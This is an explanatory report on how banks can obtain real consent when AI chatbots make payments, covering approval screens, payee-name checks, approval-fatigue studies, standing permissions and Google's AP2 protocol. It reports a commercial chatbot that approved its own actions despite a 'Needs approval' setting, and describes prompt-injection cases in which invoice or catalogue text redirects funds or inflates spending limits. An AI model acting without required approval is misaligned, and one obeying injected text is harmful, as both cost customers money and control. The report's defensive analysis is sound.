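Even without fraud, the software can apply a typed "yes" to the wrong question. A button below the payment details avoids this and doesn't need cryptography.

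A one-time code is much safer if the bank links it to the amount and payee, as Article 5 requires. The bank would then reject a code issued for a payment of 200 if it were used for one of 2,000. But the customer still shouldn't type the code into the chat, because the chatbot could then submit it itself. The message that delivers the code should also state the payee and amount, so that she sees them in something the chatbot didn't write.

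The signature on a chatbot's description is perhaps the most troublesome of the four, because it looks like much better evidence of consent than it is. Suppose the chatbot writes that it is sending 200 and the customer approves with her fingerprint, but the hash she signs is for 2,000. The bank then has a genuine signature for the larger amount, and she has only her memory of what the chatbot told her. If she had typed "yes" instead, the amount she approved would at least still be open to dispute.

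Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the customer also signs purchase details that she has seen on a trusted screen. The protocol can cover later purchases made without her too, which raises the separate question of advance consent.

### Checking the payee's name

A bound approval ensures that the money goes to the account in the instruction, but not that the account belongs to Sam. If the chatbot took the account number from a fraudster's message, the trusted display might show "Sam Okoro" above the fraudster's number, and the customer would sign both.

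Banks generally send money by account number, whatever name the payer has entered. The Council of the European Union's compromise text keeps this principle. A payment to the account number the customer specified counts as correctly executed, even if the customer also supplied a name. If the number was wrong, the bank isn't liable for defective execution, but it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money.

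A payee-name check compares the name in the instruction with the name on the account before the money leaves. Banks in the euro area have had to run this check on euro transfers since October 2025, as The Portugal Brief reports. The new regulation would extend it to credit transfers that existing law doesn't cover. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* notes that a bank that fails to run the check may have to refund the customer. This part of the regulation would apply 27 months after entry into force, later than most of the regulation.

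The Bank of Portugal's service checked 404 million payments in its first year, according to The Portugal Brief. That figure doesn't show how often the names differed, how many customers then cancelled, or whether fraud fell. Even a drop in fraud would be hard to interpret without knowing what else the banks had changed that year.

Checking the payee's name against the account holder's should help most when a fraudster changes the account number but keeps the familiar name. In RUSI's hypothetical case, hidden text in an invoice gave an agent new bank details. If the agent submitted the supplier's usual name with the fraudster's account number, the names would probably not match. If it also copied the fraudster's name from the invoice, they would match, because the account is in that name.

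When a chatbot fills in the payment, the bank should therefore compare the name on the account with the name the customer typed or saved in her contacts, not with one the chatbot found in an invoice or a photo. If there is no such name, the bank can show her the name on the account and let her decide, as Ryt Bank's terms describe for transfers to a phone number.

The check does nothing about the original mistake with the two Sams, because the landlord's name and account number belong together.

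Names can also fail to match for innocent reasons. A business may trade under one name and bank under another, and people use nicknames or change their surnames. The compromise text therefore lets the payee's bank return a payment it has good reason to suspect is fraudulent, but not solely because of the name check.

Some warnings are false alarms, so the customer needs to see exactly what the bank found. A chatbot that received the result could tell her the name is "slightly different, which is normal" when the account belongs to a stranger. The bank should show the warning on the trusted display before she signs anything, along with the name on the account if the bank is allowed to show it.

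## Do people notice what they are approving?

A customer's signature on a payment is good evidence of consent only if she read the screen before she signed. Kodathala and colleagues had to assume that customers do read it when they proved that no action in their system could run without the customer's approval. Experiments suggest that this assumption is too optimistic. Participants approved between a quarter and two-thirds of the requests that exceeded their instructions, depending on the design they were using. None of these experiments put a wrong payee into a chatbot's payment summary and counted how many customers caught it, so the evidence has to come from general assistants, coding tools and warnings in ordinary banking apps.

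### Supervising an assistant for a day

In August 2026, Yan had 113 people in the United States, none of them from the software industry, supervise an assistant through a scripted day. The assistant sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied the travel plans. It took 18 actions, 11 of which its tasks required. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had asked for or reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

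Each participant used one of three designs. In the first, they allowed or denied every action. In the second, a language model reviewed the actions, let eight through and asked the participant about the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. In the third, participants set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. All three groups saw the same plain description of each action, including any amount of money.

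| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approved reading bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 18 of 44 (40.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
| Approved $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 22 of 44 (50.0%) | 19 of 31 (61.3%) |
| Approved $25 lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 17 of 44 (38.6%) | 19 of 31 (61.3%) |

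The people who wrote their own rules blocked only 97 of 245 overreach actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 rules about money. An "ask" rule leaves the decision until the assistant requests approval, and when it did, they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants approved 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

The percentages in the last column need care because the assistant asked only participants whose rule was "ask". Ten participants had forbidden it to read private data, so they never saw the question about bank transactions, and the 23 who saw it were probably more relaxed about privacy than the group as a whole. Counting all 35, the assistant read the transactions in 17 cases, or 49%. That is still more than in the other two groups, but the gap is much smaller than in the table.

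People who approve an action the task didn't require may have noticed it and wanted it. Yan counted such actions as overreach whether or not the participant wanted them. A person who reads "$12 travel insurance" and says yes has consented to buy it, even though the idea was the assistant's. Almost everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which seems harmless.

When asked about similar situations before the task, some participants had said the assistant should never take such an action. When the action later came up under an "ask" rule, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may have clicked without thinking, and the study can't separate the two.

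Participants' ratings of how much control they had did not differ reliably between the designs, so a bank can't judge its confirmation step by asking customers whether they feel in control.

The study was a simulation, so nobody could lose real money or expose a real bank account. Yan also recruited some participants later, only for the group that wrote rules, so part of that group was not randomly assigned. The later recruitment probably didn't create the main result. Among the randomly assigned participants, the group that wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action, compared with 20 points less in the full sample. However, only 16 of the randomly assigned participants had written rules. The difference between writing rules and automated review is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple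 comparisons.

A bigger problem is that the three designs differ in several ways at once. People who wrote rules saw fewer prompts, made some decisions earlier and perhaps trusted the assistant more because they had already given it instructions. Yan compared the designs as whole systems, so the results don't show which feature made people approve more.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in people's attention as they are asked to approve one action after another. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) connect it to an older problem with automation. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it goes wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi base their argument on earlier research and do not report a new experiment.

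If attention runs out, additional prompts could make people less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, worked through this argument with a simulated reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, called the capacity, and then becomes less reliable with each further one:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, requests reviewed − capacity))

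With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions after 35 requests, but only 20% after 65. Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. That share fell to 42% when only the riskiest 64% of actions were sent, because the reviewer was less tired when the dangerous requests arrived. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's tiredness by hiding one harmful request among many harmless ones.

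The simulation shows that the argument is coherent, but Turan acknowledges that the result follows from an assumed decline that nobody measured in people. Turan also excludes banking fraud from the argument because investigators can eventually establish whether a payment was fraudulent. An investigation may identify which payments were dangerous, but it doesn't make a tired customer more attentive.

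In Yan's study, the people who saw the most prompts blocked the most overreach, spending about eight seconds on each decision. Eighteen prompts in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so this isn't strong evidence against fatigue. But it does show that people who see fewer prompts don't necessarily answer them more carefully.

Much of the concern about fatigue comes from coding tools. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. The user's review was part of the problem in 105 of them. Automatic approval played a role in 80 and uninformative prompts in 31, and some involved both. These reports show that people do give up on checking, but not how often, since few users would publicly complain about a prompt that worked.

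Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely participants checked an agent depended on the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had. Salerno and colleagues warn that someone may keep approving a type of action because they are tired, not because they favour it.

#### Are bank transfers different?

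People may pay more attention to a bank transfer than to a file edit, because transfers are rarer and have more serious consequences. Zhong and colleagues note that a coding agent may carry out hundreds of file operations in one session. Ryt AI's customers, by contrast, each made fewer than two transactions a month on average in 2025, and a person about to lose 200 has good reason to look at the screen.

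This reply is convincing about tiredness but less so about habit, because a customer can get into the habit of pressing Approve without ever being tired. Suppose she makes ten payments a month by chat and the software gets 1% of them wrong. She will see a wrong summary about once every ten months, after roughly a hundred correct ones. By then, she may press Approve automatically, as she presses Enter after a password.

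Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a report for Britain's payments regulator, raises the same concern about payment warnings. It suggests, based on research in other fields, that too many could cause fatigue and "muscle memory".

### Warnings in a banking app

The best direct evidence comes from an experiment with a mock banking app. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, showed UK adults three payments: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop advertised on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One was fraudulent and contained clues a careful reader could find. Participants had a financial incentive to make the legitimate payments and avoid the fraudulent one. In total, 8,958 people decided on all three.

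With an app much like those that banks already offered, 22% of participants made the fraudulent payment. Adding text that stressed how much money they could lose reduced the figure by about a fifth. Adding prominent buttons to cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank reduced it to about 10%. The best version combined these buttons with warnings that appeared mainly on suspicious payments, and only 4% of the people who used it made the fraudulent payment.

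The buttons also put people off legitimate payments. Participants made 57% of these with the ordinary app, about 43% with the extra buttons, and 50% with the best version. Even 57% would alarm a bank, but Akesson and colleagues had told participants in advance that some requests might not be legitimate, which presumably made them more suspicious than they would be at home. The comparisons between versions are therefore more useful than the percentages.

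The experiment gives some support to the idea that people stop paying attention to warnings. The text about losing money no longer had a significant effect when the fraudulent payment came third, and Akesson and colleagues suggest that participants had become desensitised. Practice may also explain this, because people using the ordinary app made the fraudulent payment 27% of the time when it came first but 18% when it came third, which left less for a warning to prevent. However, the best version still reduced that 18% to 1%, so the text warnings had plenty of room to make a difference and did not.

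If Akesson and colleagues are right, one kind of warning lost its effect within three payments, which makes it harder to argue that people will keep heeding warnings because payments are important. The buttons kept working, perhaps because they gave people something to do besides continuing.

Only 33% of UK adults surveyed said they read payment warnings, according to FF News' *Banks’ Scam Warnings Failing to Stop Customers from Taking Risks*. Tunic Pay, which commissioned the survey, sells fraud prevention to banks and so has an interest in such a result, and people may not know how often they read warnings. Still, the figure is consistent with the weak effect of text in the experiment.

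All of this evidence concerns scams, where the customer has a false belief about the person she is paying. If a chatbot picks the wrong Sam, she already knows which Sam she meant and only has to check the name on the screen. If she does check, the mistake should be easier to detect than a skilled liar.

### Asking less often

The case for fewer prompts is weaker than it first appears, because Yan's second and third designs both cut prompts by about 40% and neither blocked more overreach. In the banking experiment, restricting warnings to suspicious payments did not significantly reduce fraud by itself, but it raised the share of legitimate payments that people made by 8 percentage points and made the extra buttons more effective. The targeting didn't have to be perfect, since occasional false alarms lowered that share by about 3 points and did not significantly change fraud.

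A bank therefore has good reason to drop warnings from routine payments, mostly because customers will find the app less annoying. It has much less reason to drop the confirmation step, because that is where the customer agrees to the payment, while a warning only tells her that something may be wrong.

Yan suggests that the software could offer to stop asking about a recipient after the user has repeatedly approved messages to them. The warning from Salerno and colleagues applies here. Five quick approvals of payments to Sam might mean that the customer trusts Sam, or that she was in a hurry each time.

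### Showing the payee, the amount and the consequence

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment on how much the content of the approval screen matters. The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media, and each decided whether to approve 12 requests from an agent doing office work. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

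In one example, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden text in a supplier's note causes the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent's last request, to send that file to the auditor, looks fine on its own. Hossain and colleagues compared four screens, with 20 people using each.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
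|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

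The second screen most resembles a payment summary showing the payee and amount. Its users approved fewer forbidden requests than people who saw only a short description, and almost as many legitimate ones. This supports showing "£200.00 to Sam Okoro, account ending 4410" on the trusted display instead of "Send 200 to Sam?". But details aren't sufficient, since between a third and three-fifths of the people who saw Yan's prompts approved the lounge pass even though the prompts stated its price. Neither study tested putting the payee and amount first on the screen, although that seems a sensible precaution if people stop reading early.

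The fourth screen quoted the user's original instruction and briefly stated what the action would do, given the earlier steps. It did not say that the request was forbidden. A bank's equivalent might be "You paid Sam Okoro £200.00 an hour ago. This would be a second payment." A customer could easily miss the earlier payment if the screen showed only the new one. Fixed code can find it in her account history.

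It is uncertain whether organising the facts this way helps. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer forbidden requests with the new screen than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The new screen was no better for violations that depended on a chain of several steps; people approved 7 of 30 with either version. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and note that habitual approval could be a much greater problem when forbidden requests are rare. Half the requests in this study were forbidden, which gave participants good reason to stay alert.

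Their software did better when it could block an action without asking anyone. In a separate test with simulated tasks, one agent carried out forbidden actions in 52 of 120 runs when every request was approved, and in 6 of 120 when the software blocked any request that looked forbidden or that it couldn't check. This blocking also prevented a few legitimate tasks from finishing. If a bank's own code can establish that a payment is a duplicate or exceeds a limit the customer set, the bank shouldn't rely on the customer to notice.

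### Flagging new payees

Australian banks offer the most extensive evidence on warnings about new payees. Their payee-name check runs when a customer first pays an account by its number, and customers used it more than 100 million times between July 2025 and March 2026. According to Australian Payments Plus' *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers* (2026), customers of one bank abandoned more than 450,000 payments after the check found that the name didn't match the account.

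This shows that many people notice a warning about a specific payee. How well the warning protects them is less clear, because the announcement doesn't include the number of customers who saw "no match" and paid anyway. Just over 10,000 of the abandoned payments, or about 2%, were going to accounts on a financial crime list. The others may have included undetected scams, typing errors and legitimate payments to people whose accounts were under another name.

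NAB (2023), a large Australian bank, reports that customers abandoned 12% of the payments that triggered one of its prompts. iTnews' *NAB prompts lead customers to reconsider $50m in payments* explains that the bank runs a fraud check when a customer enters a payee for the first time. Most of the other 88% may have been legitimate, since a fraud check will flag many honest payments. We can't tell whether 12% is a good result without knowing how many of the payments were scams.

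Surveys give a mixed picture of how well people understand name checks. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports that 68% of people in Latvia had noticed the European version by February 2026, and half of them said that such checks had helped to prevent an incorrect transfer. The Independent's *Some people ‘ignoring crucial name-check warnings when making bank transfers’* reports that about 8% of people in a British survey for Lloyds Bank said they had gone ahead with a transfer although the name and number did not match exactly. LBC's article of the same title reports that only 24% said they would recognise "no match" as a possible sign of a scam. Fraudsters also prepare their victims for the warning, and Britain's Payment Systems Regulator observed in 2021 that more of them were tricking people into ignoring it.

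A flag for new payees is still useful, particularly when the account number came from an invoice or a photo. But it would mislead the customer with two Sams. Only her colleague is a new payee, so the flag would appear on the payment she wants and not on the mistaken one. To catch that mistake, the software would have to tell her that she has two payees called Sam and ask which one she means.

### Delaying payments that cannot be reversed

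A delay gives customers time to discover that they have made a mistake or that someone has lied to them. Australian Payments Plus describes a customer in Newcastle who was about to pay $6,000 to what looked like a legitimate business. The name check found a mismatch, and branch staff suggested checking the business's registration and insurance. Both the delay and the staff's advice helped the customer, who came back the next day and confirmed that it was a scam.

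The experiment by Akesson and colleagues supports letting customers postpone a payment, but its buttons also let them cancel it or call the bank, so the results don't show how much the option to postpone contributed. The experiment also didn't test a delay that the bank imposes. FF News reports that three-quarters of people in the Tunic Pay survey doubted that delays of up to 72 hours work, but this is only their opinion and doesn't measure the effect of such delays.

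Most payments are legitimate, and Axiom Economics warns that delaying them harms the people and businesses waiting for the money. It would make little sense to hold every RM50 lunch payment for an hour. A delay is better suited to a large first payment over an instant system, where the bank may be unable to get the money back.

A delay alone will do little to correct a misunderstanding. If the customer didn't notice her landlord's name when she pressed Approve, she has no reason to think about the payment again while the bank holds it. The bank would have to show her the details a second time, preferably in a form she doesn't dismiss by habit. A notification such as "At 3 p.m., £200.00 will go to Sam Reyes, whom you usually pay on the 1st" might make her stop, though none of these studies tested one.

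## Can a customer consent in advance?

A customer who doesn't want to approve every payment can give a standing permission, which is consent in advance to a class of actions within stated limits. An example is "Pay the electricity company up to £120 a month until March." She knows whom she is paying and the most it can cost, but she won't see February's bill before the money leaves her account. She has consented to the limits, which protect her only if they describe what she wants and fixed code enforces them.

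The main attraction is that payments can go ahead while she is away. One example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, which describes Google's payment system for shopping agents, is a request to buy two concert tickets as soon as they become available, for no more than $1,000. If the agent had to wait for her to wake up, the tickets might be gone. A regular bill is less urgent, but if habit would stop her reading the screen each month anyway, little is lost by not asking. (Many people may still prefer to be asked, as most of Yan's rule-writers did.)

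The objection to advance consent is that a customer must know what a particular action will do before she can consent to it, and she can't know that about a bill the company hasn't written yet. Kodathala and colleagues answer this by counting agreement to a set of limits as consent to any action within them. That seems reasonable for a bill, but the customer's circumstances can change. If she moves house in January, the February payment will be within every limit even though she no longer wants it. A standing permission is also more useful to an attacker than a single approval, because anyone who takes control of the chatbot can spend up to the limit without asking her.

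### Setting limits that a bank can test

Her sentence about the electricity company is not yet precise enough to enforce. "Up to £120 a month" could limit each payment or the month's total, and "until March" may or may not include March. The bank's software should turn the sentence into exact limits and show them on a trusted display before she agrees. Suppose she settles on these:

| Limit | Her permission | What can still go wrong |
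|---|---|---|
| Payee | The company's account ending 3307 | The company charges her for something else |
| Amount per payment | £120 | Several smaller payments add up to more |
| Total | £120 in a calendar month | A wrong payment is below £120 |
| Number of uses | Two payments a month | One of the two is a mistake |
| Expiry | 31 March | A wrong payment leaves before then |
| Purpose | Household electricity | The bank can't tell what the company is charging for |

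The chatbot then makes four requests:

| Request | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| £95 to the account ending 3307 in January | Pays |
| A £134 bill in February, submitted as £80 and then £54 | Pays the £80 and refuses the £54, which would bring the month's total to £134 |
| £95 in March to an account ending 9021, taken from an emailed invoice | Refuses, because the account is different |
| £95 in April | Refuses, because the permission has expired |

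A limit on each payment would not have stopped the split bill, since both parts are below £120. A limit on the monthly total does stop it, but the company has then received only £80 of the £134, and the customer may not know she is in arrears. It would be better for the chatbot to compare the whole bill with the limit first and ask her about it.

The payee limit would also have protected the small business in RUSI's invoice case. The business had limited how much the agent could pay, but apparently not which accounts it could pay.

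Even the January payment could be wrong. The £95 might be for a boiler repair plan that the company also sells, and the payment would still meet the limits on payee, amount and date. A bank can normally see who is being paid but not what for, so purpose is the hardest limit to enforce.

The bank has to update the month's running total in the same operation that starts each payment, just as it does with the record of a single-use approval. Otherwise the £80 and £54 payments could both go through if they arrived together.

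Limits for separate payees add up too. If the customer extends her permission to the gas and water companies at £120 each, the chatbot can spend £360 a month, even though the limit for each payee is still the £120 she approved. Dakota, whose payment software supports permissions of this kind, lets users add a payee only if the permission has an overall limit on the amount or the number of payments. Replacing a payee counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unspent budget.

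Some payment systems already enforce standing permissions, without relying on a chatbot to remember its instructions. In Britain, a customer can set up variable recurring payments, which let another company take payments of different amounts from her bank account within limits she has approved. India's rules for recurring payments generally require that the customer authenticate when she sets up the permission and be notified before each later payment, so that she has a chance to stop it. UPI, India's instant payment system, also lets an account holder delegate payments to another person, either within a limit or subject to her approval each time.

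### How AP2 works

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) can record both a user's approval of a finished purchase and permission for a later one. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced version 0.2, which added payments made while the user is absent. Google released this version in April 2026, and the documentation still describes it. The details may change because FIDO's payments group is developing specifications that draw on AP2 and a related Mastercard system, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*.

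The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, fills the cart and arranges the payment. It normally uses a language model.
- The Trusted Surface is the screen that shows the user what she is authorising and obtains her consent. It may not use a language model.
- The merchant sells the goods and signs the checkout, a record of what is in the cart and what it costs.
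- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment.
- The merchant's payment processor handles the payment.

The company that runs the shopping agent can also provide the Trusted Surface in its own app, as long as fixed code controls that part of the app. It can then sign on the user's behalf with its own key. Merchants and wallets that accept this signature have no signature from the user's own device, so they are trusting the company to have shown her the right screen.

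The user authorises a purchase with two mandates. The merchant uses the checkout mandate to see what the agent may buy, while the credential provider and the processor use the payment mandate to see what it may pay. Each final mandate contains a hash of the merchant-signed checkout, so a thief can't use the payment mandate for a £20 book to pay for a different cart.

In direct mode, the user sees the finished checkout on the Trusted Surface and approves it, much as a bank customer approves a single payment. Autonomous mode takes six steps:

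1. The agent drafts two open mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished cart. They also contain the agent's public key.
2. The Trusted Surface shows her the limits. She agrees and authenticates, perhaps with her fingerprint, and the Trusted Surface creates the signed mandates.
3. After she has left, the agent fills a cart and the merchant signs the checkout.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for that checkout and signs them with its private key.
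5. The credential provider compares the payment mandates with her limits and issues a payment token. The merchant does the same with the checkout mandates before it takes the payment.
6. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts, which record whether they accepted or rejected the mandates.

A thief can't use a stolen open mandate, because only the agent has the key to sign the closed mandate that goes with it. If a merchant can't tell whether a purchase meets the limits, it can bring the user back to approve the finished checkout. The mandates and receipts can also serve as evidence in a dispute.

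AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model in the system as a possible attacker. That assumption is sensible, but the rule against double spending still relies largely on the agent to comply. The agent must not use an open mandate for a second purchase until it has a receipt rejecting the first. The payment companies may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. AP2 suggests that fixed code should check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. This would help if an attacker had manipulated only the language model, but not if the attacker controlled the whole agent.

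AP2 covers only purchases from merchants, not balance queries or transfers between people. A payment mandate must name a merchant and include the hash of that merchant's checkout, and an instruction such as "send 200 to Sam" has neither. AP2's designers plan to support instant bank transfers such as Pix, but this would mainly give shoppers another way to pay a merchant. They also suggest other kinds of action could use the same method of authorisation in future.

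The protocol also has little track record. AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* says its sample programs use mock payment providers, and Aviv found no complete public deployment to test.

### The electricity permission in AP2

The customer's permission to pay electricity bills of "up to £120 a month" could work in AP2 if the electricity company acted as a merchant and signed each bill as a checkout. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight kinds of limit, including permitted payees, a range of amounts for each payment, a budget, a frequency and a range of dates, but none is a monthly total. The budget applies to the whole life of the mandate, so a developer has to approximate the monthly limit.

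One option is a mandate that allows a single payment of up to £120 each month. The companies checking the mandate would then refuse the £54 payment in February because it came too soon after the £80 one. They would also refuse a £10 correction to a £95 bill, even though the total of £105 would be under the limit.

The developer could instead allow payments at any time, each up to £120, with a budget of £360 for the three months. The split bill would then go through in full, but a faulty or manipulated agent could spend all £360 in January. AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limit, so one could define a monthly spending limit, but every company that checks the mandate would have to support it, because they must treat any limit they don't recognise as failed.

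Units are another possible source of error. AP2 defines the range for a payment in the currency's smallest unit, such as cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50. It states no unit for the budget, and its example budget is 1000.00. If one program writes a budget of 36000, meaning pence, and another reads it as pounds, the customer's £360 limit becomes £36,000 and the signature is still valid.

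A bank can check a transaction against a customer's limits only if it receives those limits. Merchants, card issuers and card networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for them to get this information.

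### A valid signature on the wrong limits

Aviv's analysis of version 0.2 lists 48 threats, eight of which had a high risk score in at least one type of deployment before any safeguards. Aviv's team built its own test system and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight.

In the most relevant example, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50 while she is away. One part of the agent is supposed to compare the draft mandates with her request, but an update to its written instructions now lets it accept differences that the circumstances seem to justify.

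A dishonest merchant takes advantage of this. The merchant claims in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and that the payee will be determined at checkout. Its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The agent copies the range into the draft and leaves the payee unspecified, so the draft now allows a payment of $80 to anyone.

The Trusted Surface presents the $80 as headroom for a camera expected to cost $50. The user sees no warning and approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the camera, and every signature and limit is valid.

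The attack worked because software that should have flagged the higher limit did not, and because the user accepted the merchant's explanation. The higher limit was visible on the screen, and nobody forged anything. Some other listed threats produce the same result more simply. An agent might fill in a limit that the user never mentioned, or the screen might show a summary that doesn't match the fields she is signing.

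Aviv proposes that merchants' text should never justify a higher limit, and that fixed rules outside the language model should determine when to question a draft. The Trusted Surface should display the exact maximum and, if a mandate has no payee restriction, state that plainly. It should also reject a mandate if its maximum exceeds the user's own, or if it has no payee restriction and she hasn't explicitly authorised that.

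These are good rules, but the last one works only if the Trusted Surface has her real limit. If she typed "$50" in the chat, a language model may have extracted the number, and the model could have been misled by then. Entering the maximum directly on the Trusted Surface would be safer. A bank could have its customer enter the £120 the same way, so that a request on an electricity bill for "£200 to allow for adjustments" couldn't change it.

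### Checking permissions at the moment of payment

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) examines what can go wrong in an earlier version of AP2 when an agent retries a payment, runs several tasks at once, or leaves a mandate in a log where somebody can copy it. The paper proposes placing a program between the agent and the merchant. Before each payment, the program checks that the mandate belongs to this situation and that nobody has used it before.

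For the first check, the program computes a hash and compares it with one in the signed mandate:

context hash = SHA-256(task, agent, merchant, scope of the action)

If somebody redirects a mandate to another merchant, the hashes differ and the program refuses the payment. The second check relies on the mandate's one-time number, which the program accepts only once.

In simulations, the program stopped every replayed or redirected mandate, while an ordinary check of the signature and expiry date stopped none. This difference is less impressive than it sounds, because Lan and colleagues left both of the program's protections out of the ordinary version, and a valid mandate passes a signature test every time someone submits it. More usefully, each protection stopped attacks the other missed, and together they took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second, so speed is a poor reason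 to leave them out.

Neither check would have prevented the $80 camera purchase, because the agent used the user's mandate once, for the right task and at the intended merchant. A customer wants the bank to accept a monthly permission more than once, so each payment would need its own one-time number, and the bank would count the payments against the permission as a whole.

### Limiting wrong payments in a batch

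Businesses often authorise many payments together and then revise them. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. Before leaving, the payer approves the original recipients, one replacement for each, and a rule that at most one recipient may change. The payer later replaces the recipient of the 12 units. The payments fall due before the payment system can verify that decision, and an attacker controls the agent.

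Every payment the attacker can submit has a valid approval, so the damage depends on which combinations the system allows. The system could limit the total that can go to replacements, but a limit below 12 would block the payer's legitimate change. Zheng and colleagues instead limit the number of payments to replacements.

| Limit on replacements | The attacker's best combination | Sent to the wrong recipients |
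|---|---|---|
| 12 units in total | 12 to the old recipient, and 4 to each of the other three replacements | 24 |
| One payment | 12 to the old recipient, and 4 to one of the other replacements | 16 |

They proved that no other rule can reduce the 16 while still allowing every plan the payer approved. One of those plans changes only the second recipient. An attacker who follows it exactly sends 12 units to the old recipient and 4 to an unwanted replacement, and the system can't refuse without blocking a plan that might have been the right one. More generally, if the payer allows up to q changes of recipient and the amounts stay the same:

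largest wrong total = the sum of the 2q largest payments

With one change, that is 12 + 4.

The gains were smaller in larger tests. With 16 to 64 payments, a quarter of which could change, limiting the number reduced the largest wrong total by 16% to 17% on one set of amounts and by 10% to 13% on another. In 760 cases built around a change to a single payment, the reduction was only 2.7%. In a test with software from MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, the method allowed all 37 legitimate plans.

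Most of the possible loss therefore remains. If the bank can confirm the current list of recipients before paying, the loss in this model falls to zero, so that check should come first. A limit on the number of changes is useful for payments that can't wait, such as wages due that day.

### How today's agents handle permissions

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. None of the five was a banking chatbot, but a bank has to solve the same problems.

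The proposals had three main aims. Twelve tried to save users work, for example by letting them write rules in ordinary language. Eleven expressed the rules in a formal structure, and twelve enforced them without relying on a language model's judgement. No proposal achieved all three aims, although Michael and Roesner think it is feasible. The electricity permission needs all three because the customer starts with an ordinary sentence, the bank has to turn it into exact limits, and code has to apply those limits to every payment.

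Five of the proposals save the user even more work by predicting her permissions from the context. Predicting that she would agree may be acceptable for opening a file, but a payment needs her actual agreement.

The commercial agents tended either to ask for approval constantly or to decide for themselves. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked the user to approve every action that its permission settings covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve an action in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT controlled a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions at all.

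Anthropic's Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but the chatbot sometimes approved actions itself. It once drafted an email without asking, and when Michael and Roesner asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They could not turn this behaviour off while keeping the setting. These products change quickly and may work differently now. An unsent draft is harmless, but if a chatbot did the same with a bank transfer, a customer who had chosen to approve each payment could lose money without being asked.

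Users may also be unable to change or withdraw a permission later. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let them do so, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Commercial agents usually did better, but Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, offered no way to withdraw folder access granted in an earlier session. AP2 recommends that shopping agents let users manage their active mandates, but doesn't require it. The electricity customer will need that option when she moves house in January, because her permission otherwise lets the chatbot keep paying bills for the old address until 31 March.

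## How can customers see, stop and undo what the chatbot did?

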